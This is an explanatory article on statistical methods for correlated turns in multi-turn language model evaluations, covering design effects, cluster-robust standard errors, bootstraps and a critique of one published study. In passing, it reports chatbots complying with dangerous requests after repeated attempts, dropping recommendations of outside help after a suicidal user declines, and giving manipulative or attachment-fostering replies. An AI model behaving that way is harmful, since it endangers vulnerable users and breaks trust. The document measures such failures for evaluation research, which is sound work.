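# Statistical methods for dependence between turns in multi-turn evaluations of language models

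## What is a multi-turn evaluation, and why are its turns not independent?

A multi-turn evaluation tests a language model over a whole conversation instead of a single question and answer. Researchers run these tests because some behaviour only appears over time. For example, a chatbot may refuse a dangerous request at first but comply on the fifth attempt, or gradually start acting as a user's only friend. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A few hundred conversations yield thousands of turns, but these are not independent observations, because turns from the same conversation share a topic and a user, and earlier turns shape later ones. Statistical formulas that assume independence can therefore give badly wrong results.

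### The parts of an evaluation

A multi-turn evaluation starts from a scenario, which is fixed material such as an opening question, a persona for the user, or a script. A person or a program plays the user, the model under test replies, and a judge (a person or another language model) labels the result.

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) used all of these parts in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* to measure how often chatbots behave as if they were human, for instance by claiming to have feelings or a childhood. They wrote 120 base questions, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro adapted each one to eight settings, which gave 960 opening messages. The same model then simulated the user and continued each conversation to five turns. Three judge models checked every reply for 13 behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present when at least two judges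 detected it.

An evaluation can label whole conversations instead of individual turns. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that play a friend or romantic partner. A judge model read each finished conversation, labeled it safe or unsafe, and cited the offending replies in the unsafe ones. The data are therefore one label per conversation and, for unsafe conversations, the turn of the first offending reply.

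Studies differ most in how they produce the user's messages. The simplest method replays prewritten messages. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a stored "yes" or "that one" stops making sense as soon as the model asks a different question from the one in the original conversation. *SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that prewritten messages make conversations shallow and unnatural. A simulated user avoids both problems, but the results then depend on the simulated user as well as the model. Liao and colleagues tried four simulated users on the same 130 settings, with the same three models and the same judge, and the share of unsafe conversations ranged from 5.13% to 18.65%.

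### What independence means

Two events are independent if knowing that one happened does not change the probability of the other. Write Y₁ = 1 if the first turn of a conversation is unsafe and Y₂ = 1 if the second is. Independence then requires

P(Y₂ = 1 | Y₁ = 1) = P(Y₂ = 1),

or, equivalently, that the probability of both being unsafe is the product of the two separate probabilities.

Turns can be independent even if their risks differ, for example if the tenth turn is riskier than the first in every conversation. They can also be dependent without one turn affecting another. Suppose half of all conversations are about holiday plans and never go wrong, while the other half are about self-harm, and each reply in those has a 10% chance of being unsafe whatever came before. Across all conversations, 5% of replies are unsafe. But an unsafe reply can only occur in a self-harm conversation,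 so after one, the chance that the next reply is unsafe doubles to 10%, even though no reply has influenced any other.

### Where the dependence comes from

That example shows the most ordinary source of dependence, traits that a whole conversation shares. Topic is one. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 3.80% of conversations overall but in 27% of those that probed infidelity, where the companion behaves as if it were cheating on the user. Chance events early in a conversation can have the same effect, since they set a tone that lasts. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far models encourage one-sided emotional attachment, fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in scores among its sources. Of the variation that the experimental design did not explain, 17.9% went with the individual run of the conversation and 3.1% with the user's persona.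 (There were only four personas, so the second figure is rough.)

Turns are also dependent because the model's input at each turn is the transcript so far, including its own earlier replies, so a bad reply becomes part of the input for later ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this effect with a simple task in which the model looked up a number in a list at each turn and added it to a running sum. The researchers then rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. The inserted errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering. More recently, *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that performance dropped by 10% to 62% after mistakes in the conversation,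 and that models often repeated the mistake they had seen, even when the experimenters had picked it at random. Both studies inserted errors into the conversation history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that this line of work had no outside environment in which an error could also persist. A model that edits files, for example, leaves its mistakes in the files as well as in the transcript.

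A model's reply also affects its later replies through the user, who reacts to it. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai and found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, the user took active steps to recover, such as correcting a misunderstanding or rewording the request. Other users changed the subject or left the repair to the model. In all these cases, a better reply would have led the user to send a different next message.

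A scripted user can create the same feedback. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user disclose suicidal thoughts and then turn down the chatbot's advice to seek outside help. The script sent another refusal only if the chatbot's latest reply still recommended such help, so the replies determined both what the user wrote next and how many refusals there were. Sending pre-written messages in a fixed order would remove this source of dependence but not the others, and it would have the drawback already described.

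Some dependence between turns comes from the choice of measure rather than from the conversation. A running count of unsafe replies, for example, can never fall, so its value at one turn nearly fixes its value at the next. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, computed 66 measures on 202 conversations and calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation of each, which is the correlation between its value at one turn and its value at the turn before. Running totals averaged 0.928, while a measure of how far the meaning moved from one turn to the next averaged 0.057. Averages over a moving window of 20 turns came to 0.910. A high value is expected here because neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 turns, which would produce an autocorrelation of 0.95 even for pure noise.

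The last source of dependence is the judge. Labelling many items in a single session is cheaper than opening a new session for each, but earlier verdicts can then affect later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgments of code, forum comments and meals, once in a clean session and once after 5 to 50 earlier judgments that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The history shifted the probability of a given answer by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier judgments had as much effect as fifty. The direction of the shift is less certain than its size, because Temkit describes a pull towards the prevailing answer, but the average score is negative, which the paper defines as a shift away from it. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites earlier work that found a contrast effect of this kind, in which models gave documents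 lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones.

Labels become dependent whether a judge is pulled towards its earlier verdicts, which makes neighbouring labels too similar, or pushed away from them, which makes the labels too different. Temkit's advice is to use a fresh session for each item. An evaluation of conversations can follow this only in part, because a judge often needs the earlier turns to understand the latest one. The judge does not need its own earlier verdicts, so the evaluator can leave them out.

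### Turns inside conversations inside scenarios

These sources operate at different levels. Turns sit inside conversations, several conversations may start from the same scenario, and one user may hold many conversations. At every level the members of a group tend to resemble each other. The number of turns can therefore give a very flattering picture of how much a study has sampled:

| Study | Turns | Conversations | Starting material | Users |
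|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 19,200 | 3,840 | 960 opening messages, from 120 questions in 8 settings | one main simulated user |
| Nepal and colleagues | 41,450 | 2,550 | 15 opening disclosures | one script |
| Schessl | 11,639 | 202 | none fixed | five people |

Schessl's data contain more than 11,000 turns but only five people, so any one person's habits appear in a large part of the data. The conversations also range from 11 to 507 turns, so the longest has far more weight than the shortest in any analysis that pools all turns. Nepal and colleagues ran each of 15 opening disclosures ten times with each of 17 chatbots. These repeats provide a good deal of information about how much a chatbot's answers to the same opening vary, but none about how it would answer other openings.

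The levels do not always form a hierarchy. Ibrahim and colleagues use every base question in every setting, so a conversation shares its question with one set of conversations and its setting with another. Statisticians call such groupings crossed rather than nested.

### The same rate from two different models

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model has 100 conversations of 10 turns each, and the judge marks 50 of the 1,000 turns as unsafe. In case A, 50 different conversations contain one unsafe turn each. In case B, five conversations are unsafe in every turn and the other 95 have no unsafe turns.

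If turns were independent and each had a 5% chance of being unsafe, a conversation would get through all ten turns safely with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 60%. The other 40% would contain at least one failure:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

| | Case A | Case B | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe turns, out of 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Conversations with any unsafe turn, out of 100 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
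| Chance that a turn is unsafe if the one before it was | 0% | 100% | 5% |

The per-turn rate is 5% in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Fifty unsafe turns in ten-turn conversations can produce anywhere from 5 failed conversations (case B) to 50 (case A). If turns were independent with a constant 5% risk, about 32 conversations would have exactly one unsafe turn and about 9 would have two or more. Failures are more clustered than this in case B and more evenly spread in case A. The cases also call for different error bars, because the failures in case B come from only five conversations.

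A developer would also want to respond differently to the two cases. In case B, the developer might look for what those five conversations have in common, perhaps a topic that the model's training missed. In case A, half of all conversations go wrong at some point, but the model recovers at once.

### Three quantities

The rate per turn is the share of all a model's replies that are unsafe. It is useful for estimating the volume of harmful text or the workload of a filter that checks every reply. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, reported the percentage of messages that showed each behaviour.

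The share of conversations with at least one failure measures exposure, which is closer to what a regulator or a worried parent would ask about. This share is meaningful only when reported with conversation length, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. Liao and colleagues therefore reported it for separate sets of conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. Averaged over ten models, it rose from 9.80% at one turn to 28.14% at seven.

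Neither the rate per turn nor the share of failed conversations shows when the first failure occurs. Suppose the 50 unsafe turns in case A all fall at turn ten. Ending every conversation after nine turns would then prevent all 50 failures. If they were instead spread evenly, with five at each of the ten turns, the same cut-off would prevent only five. Both figures are the same in either case. Among the unsafe seven-turn conversations of Liao and colleagues, 16.42% had gone wrong at the first turn, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed most of them. Conversations that end without a failure complicate the analysis because they show only that any first failure would have come after the last turn.

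If turns were independent and all carried the same risk, the per-turn rate would determine the other two quantities. Sinha and colleagues worked out this relationship for tasks in which one mistake spoils the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, the probability that the first t steps all succeed is pᵗ, which falls to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With p = 0.95 and s = 0.5, that is 13.5 steps, so fewer than half of all runs would be free of errors after turn 14. Sinha and colleagues offered the formula only as an illustration, and their own experiments showed that accuracy per turn did not stay constant. The formula fails in case B, where 95 of the 100 conversations are still clean after ten turns and nothing in the data suggests that half would have failed by the fourteenth.

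Nepal and colleagues published figures of all three kinds, counting a reply as a failure if it dropped the recommendation to seek outside help. Averaged across the 17 chatbots, 55.5% of replies to a refusal still urged the user to seek such help. In 27.4% of conversations, the chatbot kept recommending it after all ten refusals. The average number of refusals before a chatbot dropped the recommendation ranged from 0.01 to 9.94, depending on the chatbot.

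In this design, however, the share of replies that recommend help mostly reflects how many refusals it took before the chatbot stopped recommending it, so the share is not a separate piece of evidence. The refusals stop at the first reply without a recommendation. A chatbot that recommends help after the first refusal but not the second has therefore done so in one reply out of two, and a chatbot that recommends it after each of nine refusals but not the tenth has done so in nine out of ten. These percentages are not comparable with percentages from conversations of fixed length.

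## How much evidence do correlated turns contain?

Cases A and B both have 50 unsafe turns out of 1,000, so the estimated rate is 5% in each, but the two estimates are not equally reliable. The standard error measures how reliable an estimate is. It is the standard deviation of the estimates we would get by repeating the whole evaluation many times with new conversations. A 95% confidence interval usually runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above it.

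If n turns are independent and a share p of them is unsafe, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.05 and n = 1,000, that is 0.69 percentage points. This naive figure is wrong for both A and B, and it is the same for both because the formula uses only the totals.

### The design effect

Suppose there are k conversations of m turns each. Let σ² be the variance of one turn's label, which is p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no label. Let ρ be the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between the labels of two turns from the same conversation. Those two labels have covariance ρσ². Assume that labels from different conversations have covariance zero.

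The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. A conversation contains m turns and m(m − 1) ordered pairs of turns, so the variance of its total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The variances of the k conversations add up. Dividing the grand total by km to get the mean divides its variance by (km)², which leaves

Var(mean) = (σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance under independence. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) traces the term to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys that interview several people in the same neighbourhood. The effective sample size is the number of turns divided by the design effect.

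Even a small ρ matters in long conversations. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.45 for conversations of ten turns and 5.95 for conversations of a hundred. When ρ is positive, the effective sample size of k conversations cannot exceed k/ρ, however long they are, so 100 conversations with ρ = 0.05 provide at most as much evidence as 2,000 independent turns. If some pairs of turns are more correlated than others, ρ is the average correlation across pairs.

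### Cases A and B again

The covariance of two turns is the probability that both are unsafe, minus p². In case B, two turns from the same conversation are both unsafe 5% of the time, so the covariance is 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0475. That equals σ², so ρ = 1. In case A, two turns from the same conversation are never both unsafe, so the covariance is −0.0025 and ρ is −0.053.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
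| Intraclass correlation | −0.053 | 1 |
| Design effect | 0.53 | 10 |
| Effective sample size | 1,900 | 100 |
| Naive standard error (points) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Standard error with clustering (points) | 0.50 | 2.18 |
| 95% interval with clustering | 4.0% to 6.0% | 0.7% to 9.3% |

Ignoring dependence can therefore overstate or understate the evidence. In case B, the ten turns of a conversation carry no more information than one. In case A, an unsafe turn rules out a second in the same conversation, so the number of unsafe turns per conversation varies less than it would if turns were independent, and the 1,000 turns carry more information than 1,000 independent ones.

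Positive correlation is probably far more common, since the topic and user carry over from turn to turn. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which deals with repeated judgments of the same item, builds in that expectation, for example, by setting any design effect below one to one. This is sensible when a negative estimate may be noise, but it would hide a pattern like the one in case A.

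An analyst comparing two groups of conversations should estimate ρ within each group. Otherwise, the difference between the groups is counted as clustering. For one comparison between languages, *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, reports a design effect of 3.83 within groups and 5.35 with the groups pooled.

### Comparisons within conversations

Positive correlation can also make an estimate more precise than the naive formula implies. Suppose an evaluator tests whether the last five turns of ten-turn conversations are riskier than the first five by subtracting one rate from the other within each conversation. A dangerous topic raises both rates, so its effect largely cancels out.

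How much cancels depends on which turns resemble each other. Write ρ_w for the average correlation between turns in the same half of a conversation and ρ_b for the average between turns in different halves. The variance of the difference, relative to its variance under independence, is then

1 + 4ρ_w − 5ρ_b.

If every pair of turns has the same correlation ρ, the ratio of the true variance to the naive variance is 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.18 the ratio is 0.82, so the naive standard error is too large. If instead neighbouring turns have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further turn of distance, the average over all pairs is still 0.18, but the ratio is 1.85 and the naive standard error is too small. Correlation makes the comparison between the two halves more precise only if ρ_b, the average correlation between turns in different halves, is more than four fifths of ρ_w, the average correlation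 between turns in the same half.

Conversations also differ in how much they deteriorate, which adds to the variance. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example from a simulation with 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half. The outcome residuals and the treatment each had an intraclass correlation of only 0.001, yet the standard error was 0.100 with clustering and 0.004 without. The standard error of a comparison depends on the intraclass correlation of the residual multiplied by the treatment variable, which was 0.5 in the simulation.

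The same logic applies when several models answer the same prompts. *Who Gets Named* had 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt, with an intraclass correlation of 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407. Those figures apply to comparisons between prompts. When models are compared, each prompt serves as its own control, so the study instead shuffled the outcomes within each prompt to see how large a difference chance could produce. When there are several paired differences per task, the relevant intraclass correlation is that of the differences, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) specifies.

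### Autocorrelation is a different quantity

An intraclass correlation describes how alike two turns of a conversation are regardless of the distance between them, while an autocorrelation describes how alike they are at a given distance. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value's deviation from the mean is r times the previous deviation plus independent noise, so turns that are d apart have correlation rᵈ. Many papers write ρ for both r and the intraclass correlation, which can confuse readers.

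Adding up the correlations at all distances in a long series gives a variance ratio of 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r). The effective sample size for the mean of n turns is therefore

n(1 − r)/(1 + r).

For ten turns with r = 0.5 the formula gives 3.3. The exact answer is 3.8, because a short series has few distant pairs. An intraclass correlation of 0.18 gives the same 3.8, but the two kinds of dependence part ways as the conversation gets longer:

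| Effective sample size of one conversation | 10 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of turns has correlation 0.18 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Autoregressive series with r = 0.5 | 3.8 | 34 |

Later turns add new information if the correlation between turns fades quickly, but they mostly repeat the information in early turns if the correlation comes from a lasting trait of the conversation, such as its topic. In that case, only sampling more conversations will make the estimate much more precise.

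Turns can have an intraclass correlation even when there is no autocorrelation within a conversation. In the earlier example, where only the conversations about self-harm carried any risk, the autocorrelation within a conversation is zero, so the autoregressive formula makes no correction. But the intraclass correlation is 0.053, which gives a design effect of 1.47 for ten turns.

Researchers often want the correlation between two measures instead of a mean, for example between the length of a reply and its risk score. The calculation then averages products of the two measures' deviations, and products from different turns are correlated only so far as both measures are. If both series are autoregressive and unrelated to each other, the product of their autocorrelations takes the place of r:

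n(1 − r₁r₂)/(1 + r₁r₂).

Climate researchers use this version, as in *Seasonally-reversed trends in the subtropical Northwestern Pacific linked to asymmetric AMO influences*, which credits it to Bretherton and colleagues. The two formulas can give very different effective sample sizes. For 100 turns with autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.2, the product formula gives 69, while the formula for a mean gives 5 when applied with only the 0.9. Schessl used the formula for a mean when testing correlations.

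For series that are not autoregressive, *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a general version that multiplies the autocovariances of the two series at every distance. According to *Statistical approaches to temporal and spatial autocorrelation in resting-state functional connectivity*, corrections of this type are accurate only if the true correlation is zero. They are therefore enough for testing whether a correlation exists, but not for putting an interval around a strong one. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) address the more general problem, where the true correlation may not be zero, in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*.

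### Three remedies

Three methods give a valid standard error even if the analyst does not know how turns within a conversation depend on each other, provided that the conversations are independent of one another and there are reasonably many of them.

**One score per conversation.** The simplest method is to reduce each conversation to a single number and analyse those numbers as independent observations. In case B, five conversations have an unsafe share of 1 and the other 95 have a share of 0. The standard deviation of these 100 shares is 0.218, and dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 2.18 points. In case A, half of the shares are 0.1 and half are 0, so the standard error is 0.50 points. The score can be chosen to suit the question, such as whether the conversation contained any failure or how much its late turns differed from its early ones. Questions about individual turns, such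 as whether a certain wording by the user provokes unsafe replies, are harder to answer with one number per conversation.

**Cluster-robust standard errors.** This method keeps the individual turns and changes only the estimate of uncertainty. For a mean it has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean from each turn's label to get a residual.
2. Add up the residuals within each conversation.
3. Square each conversation's total and add up the squares.
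4. Divide by n² and take the square root.

In case B, a failed conversation has a residual total of 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 and a clean one has −0.5. The squares add up to 5 × 90.25 + 95 × 0.25 = 475. Taking the square root of 475 / 1,000² gives 2.18 points again. In case A, every total is either 0.5 or −0.5, so the squares add up to 25 and the same calculation gives 0.50 points. Squaring a conversation's total multiplies every residual by every other one in that conversation, so it captures any pattern of correlation between them, including a negative one.

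MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference* how the method extends to regression. The calculation first multiplies each residual by the explanatory variables and is otherwise similar. The estimated coefficients stay the same. Software usually also multiplies the variance by a small correction, which is G/(G − 1) for a simple mean with G clusters. This correction would raise the figure for case B from 2.18 to 2.19.

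The **cluster bootstrap** resamples whole conversations. The analyst draws 100 conversations at random from the 100 in the data, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn conversation keeps all its turns in order. The analyst computes the unsafe rate in this resampled dataset and repeats the procedure, say, 9,999 times. The standard deviation of the resulting rates estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval. For case B, the standard error is again about 2.18 points, and the interval runs from about 1% to 10%. Resampling single turns would remove the dependence between them and give the naive standard error of 0.69 points again.

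For a simple mean, the three methods agree. The bootstrap is most useful for statistics whose standard error has no convenient formula, such as a median.

### Clustered errors for ordinary benchmarks

Economists used these methods routinely long before they appeared in work on language models. An influential step came in November 2024, when Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended them for benchmarks whose questions come in groups. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, computed both kinds of standard error from real results of the company's models:

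| Benchmark | Questions that form a cluster | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | about the same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | about the same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | translations of one maths question | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

MGSM has 2,500 items: 250 questions, each in ten languages. A ratio of 1.88 means a design effect of about 3.5, an intraclass correlation of about 0.28, and an effective sample size of about 700. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals for reading-comprehension tests in Meta's Llama 3 report were probably too narrow. To compare two models, Miller advised taking the difference between their scores on each question and accounting for clustering in those differences. None of the three benchmarks consists of conversations, so their ratios don't show how strongly turns depend on each other.

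*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extended Miller's approach to more than two models. In simulations with three degrees of clustering, the clustered standard error averaged about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive one.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether the design effect predicts the real spread of scores. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points with 100 maths problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. An intraclass correlation of 0.74, estimated from other questions, predicted a 2.77-fold increase, but the increase on held-out questions was 3.52-fold. The prediction was too low because the templates were drawn without replacement from a small pool. A draw of 100 covered much of the pool, so its scores varied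 less than the formula implies. Correcting for this raised the predicted increase to 3.49-fold.

### Few conversations

All these methods use the sampled clusters to estimate how much clusters vary, and a handful of clusters gives a poor estimate. The usual test of an interval is its coverage, the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied to Miller with simulations in which neither ordinary nor clustered intervals reached their stated coverage in small evaluations. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the "two standard errors" rule for large samples.) Qiu found the same weakness in the cluster bootstrap. For scores on 40 programming tasks, nominal 95% intervals had 91% coverage when the tasks came from eight software repositories, 53% with two, and 0% with one, because every resample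 of a single repository is a copy of the original data.

The problem is clearest when an evaluation finds no failures. If 20 conversations of ten turns are all safe, every method described so far gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that works better near 0% and 100%, gives an upper limit of 16% for the share of conversations with a failure. If the 200 turns are treated as independent, the same formula gives an upper limit of 1.9% for the failure rate per turn. Without any failures, ρ cannot be estimated, so the data provide no way to judge how far to trust the 1.9% limit.

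MacKinnon and colleagues write that there is no "magic number" of clusters above which the standard methods are safe. Twenty can be enough if the clusters are similar, and 200 can be too few if they are not. Several corrections help:

- The first is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.09 for 20 clusters and 2.78 for five.
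- The jackknife recomputes the estimate with each cluster left out in turn and derives the standard error from how much the results vary. It tends to be more reliable than the standard formula.
- For a proportion, the analyst can put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula. In case B this gives 2.2% to 11.2%, a more plausible range than 0.7% to 9.3% when only five conversations failed.

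Anglin tested such adjustments in simulations with 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts. With 20 people, an interval similar to Wilson's had 93.0% coverage with the effective sample size alone and 94.7% with the t correction as well. Coverage for the plain cluster bootstrap stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent trials is only an approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own failure probability drawn from a beta distribution.

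For linear regression, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a "wild" cluster bootstrap in nearly all cases. To test whether an effect is zero, the analyst fits the regression with the effect forced to zero and keeps the residuals. For each conversation, the analyst either keeps the signs of all the residuals or flips them all, with equal probability. Adding these residuals back to the fitted values creates a dataset with no effect but with realistic dependence within conversations. The analyst computes the test statistic for many such datasets and checks how often it is at least as extreme as the one from the real data.

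With five clusters, the wild bootstrap has only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, too few for a precise p-value. A variant with six possible multipliers raises the number to 6⁵ = 7,776. Both versions still fail if only one or two clusters received the treatment under study, because they then rarely detect any effect.

Data from outside the evaluation can also help. Qiu estimated a design effect from earlier results and multiplied the width of the naive intervals by its square root. This raised coverage for average accuracy to between 93% and 98%, even where the bootstrap had failed completely.

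### Unequal lengths

When conversations differ in length, the average over turns and the average over conversations are different quantities. Suppose 90 conversations have ten turns each and an unsafe rate of 2%, while ten have 100 turns each and a rate of 20%. The rate over all turns is 11.5%, but the average of the conversations' rates is 3.8%. A company that wants to know how much unsafe text its model produces needs the first figure, though the second better describes a typical conversation. Analysts who switch from turns to one score per conversation may not notice that they are now estimating a different quantity.

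Long conversations also raise the design effect by more than the mean length suggests. In the formula, m should be the length of the conversation to which an average turn belongs, which is the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. In this example m is 57 turns, so with ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 6.6, and the 1,900 turns contain about as much information as 290 independent ones. Using the mean length of 19 turns instead would give a design effect of 2.8 and the equivalent of about 680 independent turns.

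A few very long conversations can make cluster-robust standard errors unreliable. MacKinnon and colleagues describe simulations in which one cluster out of 201 held half of the data, and tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so nearly 50% of the time. Very short conversations do little harm. A simple check is to leave out one conversation at a time and report how much the estimate changes.

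### Which level to cluster on

Clustering at too fine a level, for example by conversation when many conversations share a scenario, ignores dependence and produces false positives. A level that is too coarse leaves few clusters and can make intervals needlessly wide. A common rule is to choose the coarsest feasible level, and a more cautious one is to choose the level that gives the largest standard error.

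Abadie and colleagues argue that the data alone cannot settle whether to cluster, because that depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned the treatment. Clustering is appropriate if the conclusion is meant to cover clusters outside the sample, or if whole clusters received the treatment together. In their simulation, all 100 clusters were in the sample and individuals were assigned to treatment at random, so the small standard error of 0.004 was correct.

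Nepal and colleagues tested each chatbot in ten conversations from each of 15 opening disclosures. The 150 conversations per chatbot can count as the clusters if the conclusion concerns only those 15 openings, with each opening's share of the conversations held fixed. For a conclusion about suicidal disclosures in general, the clusters are the 15 openings.

When groupings cross, as questions and settings do in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, an analyst can cluster by both. Two-way clustering adds the variance clustered by question to the variance clustered by setting, then subtracts the variance clustered by each combination of question and setting, which the sum counts twice. Eight settings are very few clusters for this method. If the conclusion covers only those eight settings, clustering by question is enough.

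*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, attached 2,700 biographies to 116 usable survey questions and clustered its standard errors by both question and biography. The large effect of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

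## Have published studies treated turns as independent, and did it matter?

Few published studies of conversations correct for dependence between turns, but it is much less clear how often a correction would change their conclusions. The most detailed evidence comes from a study by Schessl, an independent researcher. In the first version, from April 2026, 42% of the associations that looked significant when all turns were pooled were no longer significant after correction. In a later revision, the figure is 46.2%, but it is only 0%, 0% and 5.3% for three public collections of conversations.

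### How the study worked

The 202 conversations were in German, with ChatGPT, Deepseek, Gemini and Claude. Half had about 36 turns or fewer. Some covered everyday topics such as cooking and travel, while others had become adversarial over long use. Claude Opus 4.6, the judge, gave each turn three yes-or-no labels, the main one being whether the reply was manipulative. Schessl wanted to know which of 66 measures, such as how far the meaning moved from one turn to the next, were correlated with these labels.

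In the first of two stages, Schessl treated all 11,639 turns as independent and tested every pairing of a measure with a label. Because so many tests would produce false positives by chance, he applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted findings to 5%. This left 81 associations.

In the second stage, each of the 81 associations had to pass two further tests at the 5% level. One test replaces the number of turns with an effective sample size, calculated from the measure's average lag-1 autocorrelation. The other is a cluster bootstrap with 2,000 resamples. Only 47 of the 81 associations passed both tests, and the other 34 (42%) failed at least one.

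Schessl gives an example of how much the first of these tests can change. A measure with an autocorrelation of 0.8 has a correlation of 0.15 with a label over 200 turns. If the turns were independent, the p-value would be 0.034. The formula cuts the 200 turns to an effective 22, which raises the p-value to 0.51, so the same correlation could easily be due to chance.

Correcting for dependence between turns does not always remove a finding. Schessl's strongest single measure had a correlation of 0.08 with the label. Exponential smoothing, which adds 30% of each new value to 70% of the previous smoothed value, doubled the correlation to 0.16. It also raised the measure's autocorrelation from 0.057 to 0.70, as it would even for pure noise. The 95% interval for the smoothed correlation is 0.142 to 0.178 without correction and 0.118 to 0.202 with it, which is more than twice as wide but still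 far from zero.

### Were the rejected findings false?

The title of the first version says 42% of turn-level findings "may be spurious". But a real association can fail a stricter test when the data are too weak to establish it.

Schessl's own check on held-out data partly supports this. Schessl set aside 50 conversations, searched for associations in the other 152, and tested whether they also appeared in the 50. An association counted as replicated if it was significant in the same direction after correction.

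| Result in the first 152 conversations | Associations | Replicated in the other 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant when pooled and after correction | 44 | 25 (57%) |
| Significant only when pooled | 30 | 9 (30%) |

If none of the 30 rejected associations were real, each would have about a 2.5% chance of replicating, so we would expect fewer than one to replicate, but nine did. Some of the nine were therefore probably real, although they are not independent evidence because related measures tend to replicate or fail together. The replication rates in the revised version are much lower, at 28.6% for associations that survived correction and 9.5% for those that did not. These rates weaken the case that some rejected associations were real, but most of the associations that survived correction also failed to replicate.

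Schessl concludes that the correction predicts which findings will generalise. An ordinary test of the difference between 57% and 30% gives a p-value of about 0.02, but it assumes that the 74 associations are independent. They come from the same conversations, and many of the measures are variants of each other, so the comparison has the same flaw that the study warns about.

The difference could also arise simply because associations that pass a stricter test tend to be stronger, and stronger associations replicate more often whichever test selects them. Testing whether the correction adds anything beyond a stricter threshold would require comparing the 44 associations that passed it with the 44 that had the smallest p-values in the pooled analysis.

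### Autocorrelation does not explain which findings failed

Schessl argues that a measure's autocorrelation, "not its raw effect size, determines whether a finding is real". If so, measures with high autocorrelation should lose more of their findings. The published results for the manipulation label, grouped here by the average autocorrelation of each category of measure, go the other way:

| Average autocorrelation of the category | Significant when pooled | Failed correction |
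|---|---|---|
| 0.06 to 0.21 | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 18 | 7 (39%) |
| 0.70 to 0.93 | 6 | 1 (17%) |

None of the three findings based on moving-window averages was lost, although these averages had an autocorrelation of 0.91. Six of the 11 findings based on "derived features", which had an autocorrelation of 0.20, were lost. There are too few findings to show that high autocorrelation protects a finding, but they don't support the claim that high autocorrelation is the decisive factor in whether a finding is lost.

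Schessl reports a different pattern, with a failure rate of 14% for "memoryless" measures and 33% for the rest. But the memoryless group excludes the derived features and a category based on text compression. Both had low autocorrelation, and eight of their 13 combined findings failed.

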